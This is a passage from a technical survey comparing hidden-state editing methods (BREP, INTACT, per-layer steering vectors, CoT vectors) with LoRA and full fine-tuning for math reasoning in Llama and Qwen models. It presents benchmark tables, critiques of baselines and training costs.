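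BREP and LoRA differ clearly only on Llama 3.1, by 3.7 points on GSM8K and 19.8 on MATH500. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing hidden states, because BREP learns only from the first 64 tokens of each solution, while LoRA presumably learned from whole solutions and stayed active for the whole answer. A LoRA trained on the same openings and switched off after eight tokens might do just as well. Liang and colleagues report no results for full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

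### INTACT and the choice of training data

Tire and colleagues compared INTACT, whose encoder inserts 16 vectors after the question, with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Both runs they describe used rank-128 LoRAs, so this comparison also lacks full fine-tuning. One LoRA was trained on GSM8K-Aug, whose solutions are bare calculations averaging 31 tokens, and the other on the Llama-Nemotron mixture, whose solutions are in ordinary language and average 750 tokens. The INTACT results in this table also come from training on GSM8K-Aug. "Three others" means SVAMP, GSM-Hard and MultiArith.

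| Model | Test | No training | INTACT | LoRA, bare calculations | LoRA, full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 44.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 | 53.1 |
| | Three others | 47.8 | 54.5 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 75.8 | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| | Three others | 66.5 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 72.3 | 83.6 | 74.2 | 87.3 |
| | Three others | 53.9 | 72.1 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

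When both methods are trained on bare calculations, LoRA scores 13 points higher than INTACT on the smallest model, and INTACT scores 8 and 9 points higher on the larger two. This is probably because LoRA makes the model write bare calculations too. Doing so helps the 1-billion-parameter model, which solves 44% of the problems in its own way, but hurts the 3-billion-parameter model, which already solves 76%. INTACT's training penalizes departures from the model's normal behavior, which limits both the benefit and the harm.

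With full explanations, LoRA beats INTACT at every size, by about 4 points on GSM8K. It seems to have needed very little data. Tire and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 200, after training on about 3,200 examples (16 per step). A 70-billion-parameter Llama generated the mathematics solutions. A gain of 7 points on the 3-billion model from so few examples suggests that this LoRA, too, mostly brought out arithmetic the model could already do, even though it changed the weights.

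In the fairest comparison, Tire and colleagues gave both LoRA and INTACT the Llama-Nemotron data and evaluated the 3-billion-parameter model on twelve tests. LoRA averaged higher on mathematics (73.6% to 71.1%) and science (74.6% to 73.6%), while INTACT averaged higher on commonsense (61.6% to 55.4%). Nearly all of INTACT's commonsense lead comes from one test, SocialIQA, where it scored 64.3% and LoRA scored 46.7%.

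INTACT's second training stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, and LoRA had no comparable stage. After the first stage alone, INTACT scored below LoRA in all three areas. Training LoRA with the same reinforcement learning would show whether any of INTACT's lead comes from the inserted vectors.

### Reinforcement learning with a vector at every position

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii and colleagues compared training all the weights, a rank-4 LoRA, and one constant vector per layer, added at every position. They used the same kind of reinforcement learning for all three. The scores below are averages over eight attempts at each of 500 GSM8K test problems.

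| Model | Trained on | Untrained | All weights | LoRA | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 0.6 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 29.3 | 82.6 | 81.9 | 76.4 |
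| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 1.1 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 66.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 84.0 |

When trained on GSM8K, a single constant vector in each layer achieves 88% to 100% of full fine-tuning's gain. Much of that gain comes from learning the answer format, because the reward requires a boxed answer and the base models rarely write one. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, the same Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B solved 51.9% and 45.6% of GSM8K problems without edits. With those scores as the baseline, the vectors still achieve about 80% of the gain on each model.

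The results in the first four rows may come from training that included the test questions. Sinii and colleagues give the size of the GSM8K training split as 8,790 problems, but it has 7,473, and adding the 1,319 test problems makes 8,792. The figure may just be a mistake. The last four rows avoid the problem because that training used only MATH, and the vectors still come within a point of full fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned Llama.

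Full fine-tuning may also have been a weak baseline in some cases. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained and tested on MATH, full fine-tuning scored 44.5%, compared with 51.4% for the vectors and 53.7% for LoRA. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters helped prevent overfitting. They also acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, and better ones might have raised the full fine-tuning score.

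They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. Their argument assumes that a steering vector can only strengthen existing features, which may not be true. The 32 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B hold 131,072 numbers, which may be enough to add new information, since ReFT stored sequences of up to 128 random tokens with an edit of only 4,097 numbers. A better argument is that this training can add little outside information, whichever parameters it changes, because the model trains on its own solutions and the reward depends only on whether each answer is right.

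### Why a vector at every position is a bias term

The last step in a transformer layer is usually the MLP, which multiplies its intermediate numbers $m$ by a matrix $W_2$ and can add a constant vector $b_2$, called a bias. If $y$ is the hidden state before this step, adding a steering vector $s$ to the layer's output gives

$$y + W_2 m + b_2 + s = y + W_2 m + (b_2 + s)$$

Saving $b_2 + s$ as the new bias therefore gives exactly the same outputs without the editing code. Llama's layers have no such bias, so $b_2$ is zero and the new bias is $s$. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their vectors layer-wise biases and comparing the method with BitFit, which fine-tunes only a model's bias terms.

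No single bias can reproduce an edit at a few positions, because a bias acts on every token. The difference shows up in attention as well. Suppose an edit adds the same vector $u$ to the value at every position. The attention weights $a_j$ sum to 1, so the head's output is

$$\sum_j a_j (V_j + u) = \sum_j a_j V_j + u$$

An edit at every position adds the whole of $u$ to each token, regardless of where that token attends, but an edit at a few positions, as in cache steering, affects each later token in proportion to how much it attends to those positions.

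"Without weight changes" literally describes INTACT and cache steering, since the original network runs on inserted vectors or an altered cache. CRFT edits states only while the model processes the prompt, and BREP adds what is nearly a bias for about eight tokens, then removes it. When a method adds a constant vector at every position, "without weight changes" describes only how the change is stored.

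However, whether a method literally freezes the weights is not always a good guide to how much of the reasoning the model does itself. INTACT's encoder has 107 million parameters outside the model, and nothing in the setup prevents it from doing part of the reasoning. Sinii and colleagues' vectors amount to a weight change, but the change is so small and uniform that the model still has to do the arithmetic for each problem.

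### One vector in one layer

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, added a single vector at one layer throughout generation. They start from an identity about attention. When the model attends to a question, a chain of thought and an answer, a head's output is a weighted average of what it gets from the chain ($o_C$) and from the rest ($o$):

$$(1-\mu)\,o + \mu\,o_C = o + \mu\,(o_C - o)$$

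Here $\mu$ is the share of attention on the chain. The second term is the chain's whole effect on that head, given the same query, keys and values. Both $\mu$ and $o_C$ vary across questions and tokens, so replacing the second term with one constant vector is an approximation that only experiments can justify.

The vector has two versions, extracted and learned. The extracted vector is the average difference between the hidden states of answer tokens with and without a chain of reasoning before them. The learned vector is trained so that the model, without the chain, matches the hidden states it has with the chain and predicts the right answer. This table gives accuracy on 1,000 GSM8K problems and the average over four tests. The untrained model was already instructed to think step by step.

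| Model | Method | Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Untrained | – | 74.6 | 56.4 |
| | Extracted vector | – | 78.2 | 58.8 |
| | Learned vector | 3,600 | 83.5 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 10.0 million | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Untrained | – | 77.4 | 54.6 |
| | Extracted vector | – | 78.6 | 55.8 |
| | Learned vector | 4,200 | 78.2 | 56.2 |
| | LoRA | 13.6 million | 78.6 | 56.0 |

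On Qwen, the learned vector's 4.5-point lead over LoRA on GSM8K exceeds the margin of error of about 3.4 points. On Llama, the differences on GSM8K are all small enough to be due to chance. The tuning favored the vectors, because Wu, Cai and colleagues searched for learning rates for each model and dataset and reported the best layer, but used the same training settings for LoRA throughout.

Averaged over the four tests, the extracted vector tends to help in the early and late layers and to fail in the middle ones. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 74.6% without a vector, 78.2% with the vector from layer 6, and 66.3% with the one from layer 14. Applying the layer 6 vector at layer 14 gave 75.3%, whereas applying the layer 14 vector at layer 6 gave 63.8%. The drop therefore seems to come from the layer 14 vector rather than from editing that layer.

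Wu, Cai and colleagues explain this by showing that middle-layer states vary more between questions, so an average captures less of what they share. Another possible reason is that the vector may push the model to finish too soon in some layers, because it comes from answer tokens, after the reasoning is over, but the model receives it while still reasoning.

The learned vector works best in the first layers, and adding vectors to more layers lowers the score. Qwen scored 83.5% with a vector in the first layer, 81.0% with vectors in the first two and 76.1% with vectors in the first three. Sinii and colleagues found instead that vectors in all layers beat a vector in any one layer when the model samples its answers. They trained their vectors together, so each could adjust to the others, while Wu, Cai and colleagues appear to have combined vectors trained separately.

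### What a few positions give up

No study has trained the same edit on the same data both at a few positions and at every position. Comparing scores across studies can't replace that experiment, because the starting scores differ too much. For example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started 21 points higher on GSM8K in Liang and colleagues' setup than in Sinii and colleagues'.

The best indirect evidence comes from the follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, in which Sinii and colleagues trained one vector at a time and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer gave more than half of the gain from full training. Adding "To" to the prompt gave three-quarters of that vector's gain, or more than a third of the gain from full training. An edit to only the first answer token could capture that part.

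The vector in the second-to-last layer did better, and its effects extended beyond the opening. It made Qwen more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", which may have kept the model from finishing too early. It also made new lines and the symbols that start a Python comment more likely. An edit that stops after eight tokens can't directly affect the choice of the hundredth token, although it may still influence that choice through the earlier text and the cache.

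Editing only the first few tokens of the answer probably loses little when a model just needs a better start, and more when it has to change a habit that recurs throughout the answer. BREP even did better with its edit limited to the opening, but Liang and colleagues had trained that edit only on openings. A direct test would repeat the reinforcement learning separately with the vectors active for the first 1, 8 or 64 answer tokens, and for all of them. If editing eight tokens gave nearly the whole gain on a base model, there would be little reason to edit more.

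### What each method costs

The table compares typical runs. The BREP count assumes one factor and one added number for each of 4,096 dimensions in 32 layers.

| Method | Model | Trained parameters | Training data | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFT | LLaMA-2-7B | 1–2 million | About 7,000 solutions | Finding and editing prompt positions |
| BREP | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 million | Openings of 5,000 solutions | Editing about eight tokens |
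| INTACT | Llama 3.2 3B | 107 million | Up to 322,712 solutions, then rewards | 0.13 seconds, then 4% more time per token |
| Vectors everywhere | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 million | Problems with known answers | Almost none |
| CoT vector | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,600 | 3,000 solutions | Almost none |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10 million | 3,000 solutions | None once merged into the weights |
| Full fine-tuning | LLaMA-2-7B | About 7 billion | 7,473 solutions | None |

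Training fewer parameters doesn't always save time. Huang and colleagues trained CRFT in four hours on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues report 0.6 GPU-hours for full fine-tuning of a model of the same size on the same problems. The hardware and the number of passes through the data may explain much of the difference, but training even a small edit requires running the whole model forward and passing the error back through it. INTACT's two stages took just under 17 GPU-hours.

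The saving is mainly in memory. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient and running totals for every weight. Sinii and colleagues point out that training only the vectors reduces this memory and the traffic between GPUs. INTACT saves less, since its encoder has more than half as many parameters as the same model's rank-128 LoRA, which has 194.5 million.

Small edits may also need fewer examples. With 100 training problems, Wu, Cai and colleagues' learned vector raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 74.6% to 78.2%, while LoRA raised it to 76.0%. With 3,000 problems, the learned vector reached 83.5% and LoRA 79.0%. The difference at 100 problems is within the margin of error, and the learned vector had the advantage in tuning.

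The original model is easy to restore with any of the edits, and also with LoRA if its added matrices are kept separate. Only full fine-tuning requires a second copy of the weights, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Edits and LoRA are therefore most convenient when many tasks share one model, because a program can keep the model in memory and switch only the edit or the LoRA matrices for each task.

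Some vectors also work in a related model. Sinii and colleagues added vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the instruction-tuned version, which gained 94% as much as it did from its own vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same transfer gave 74%. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors.
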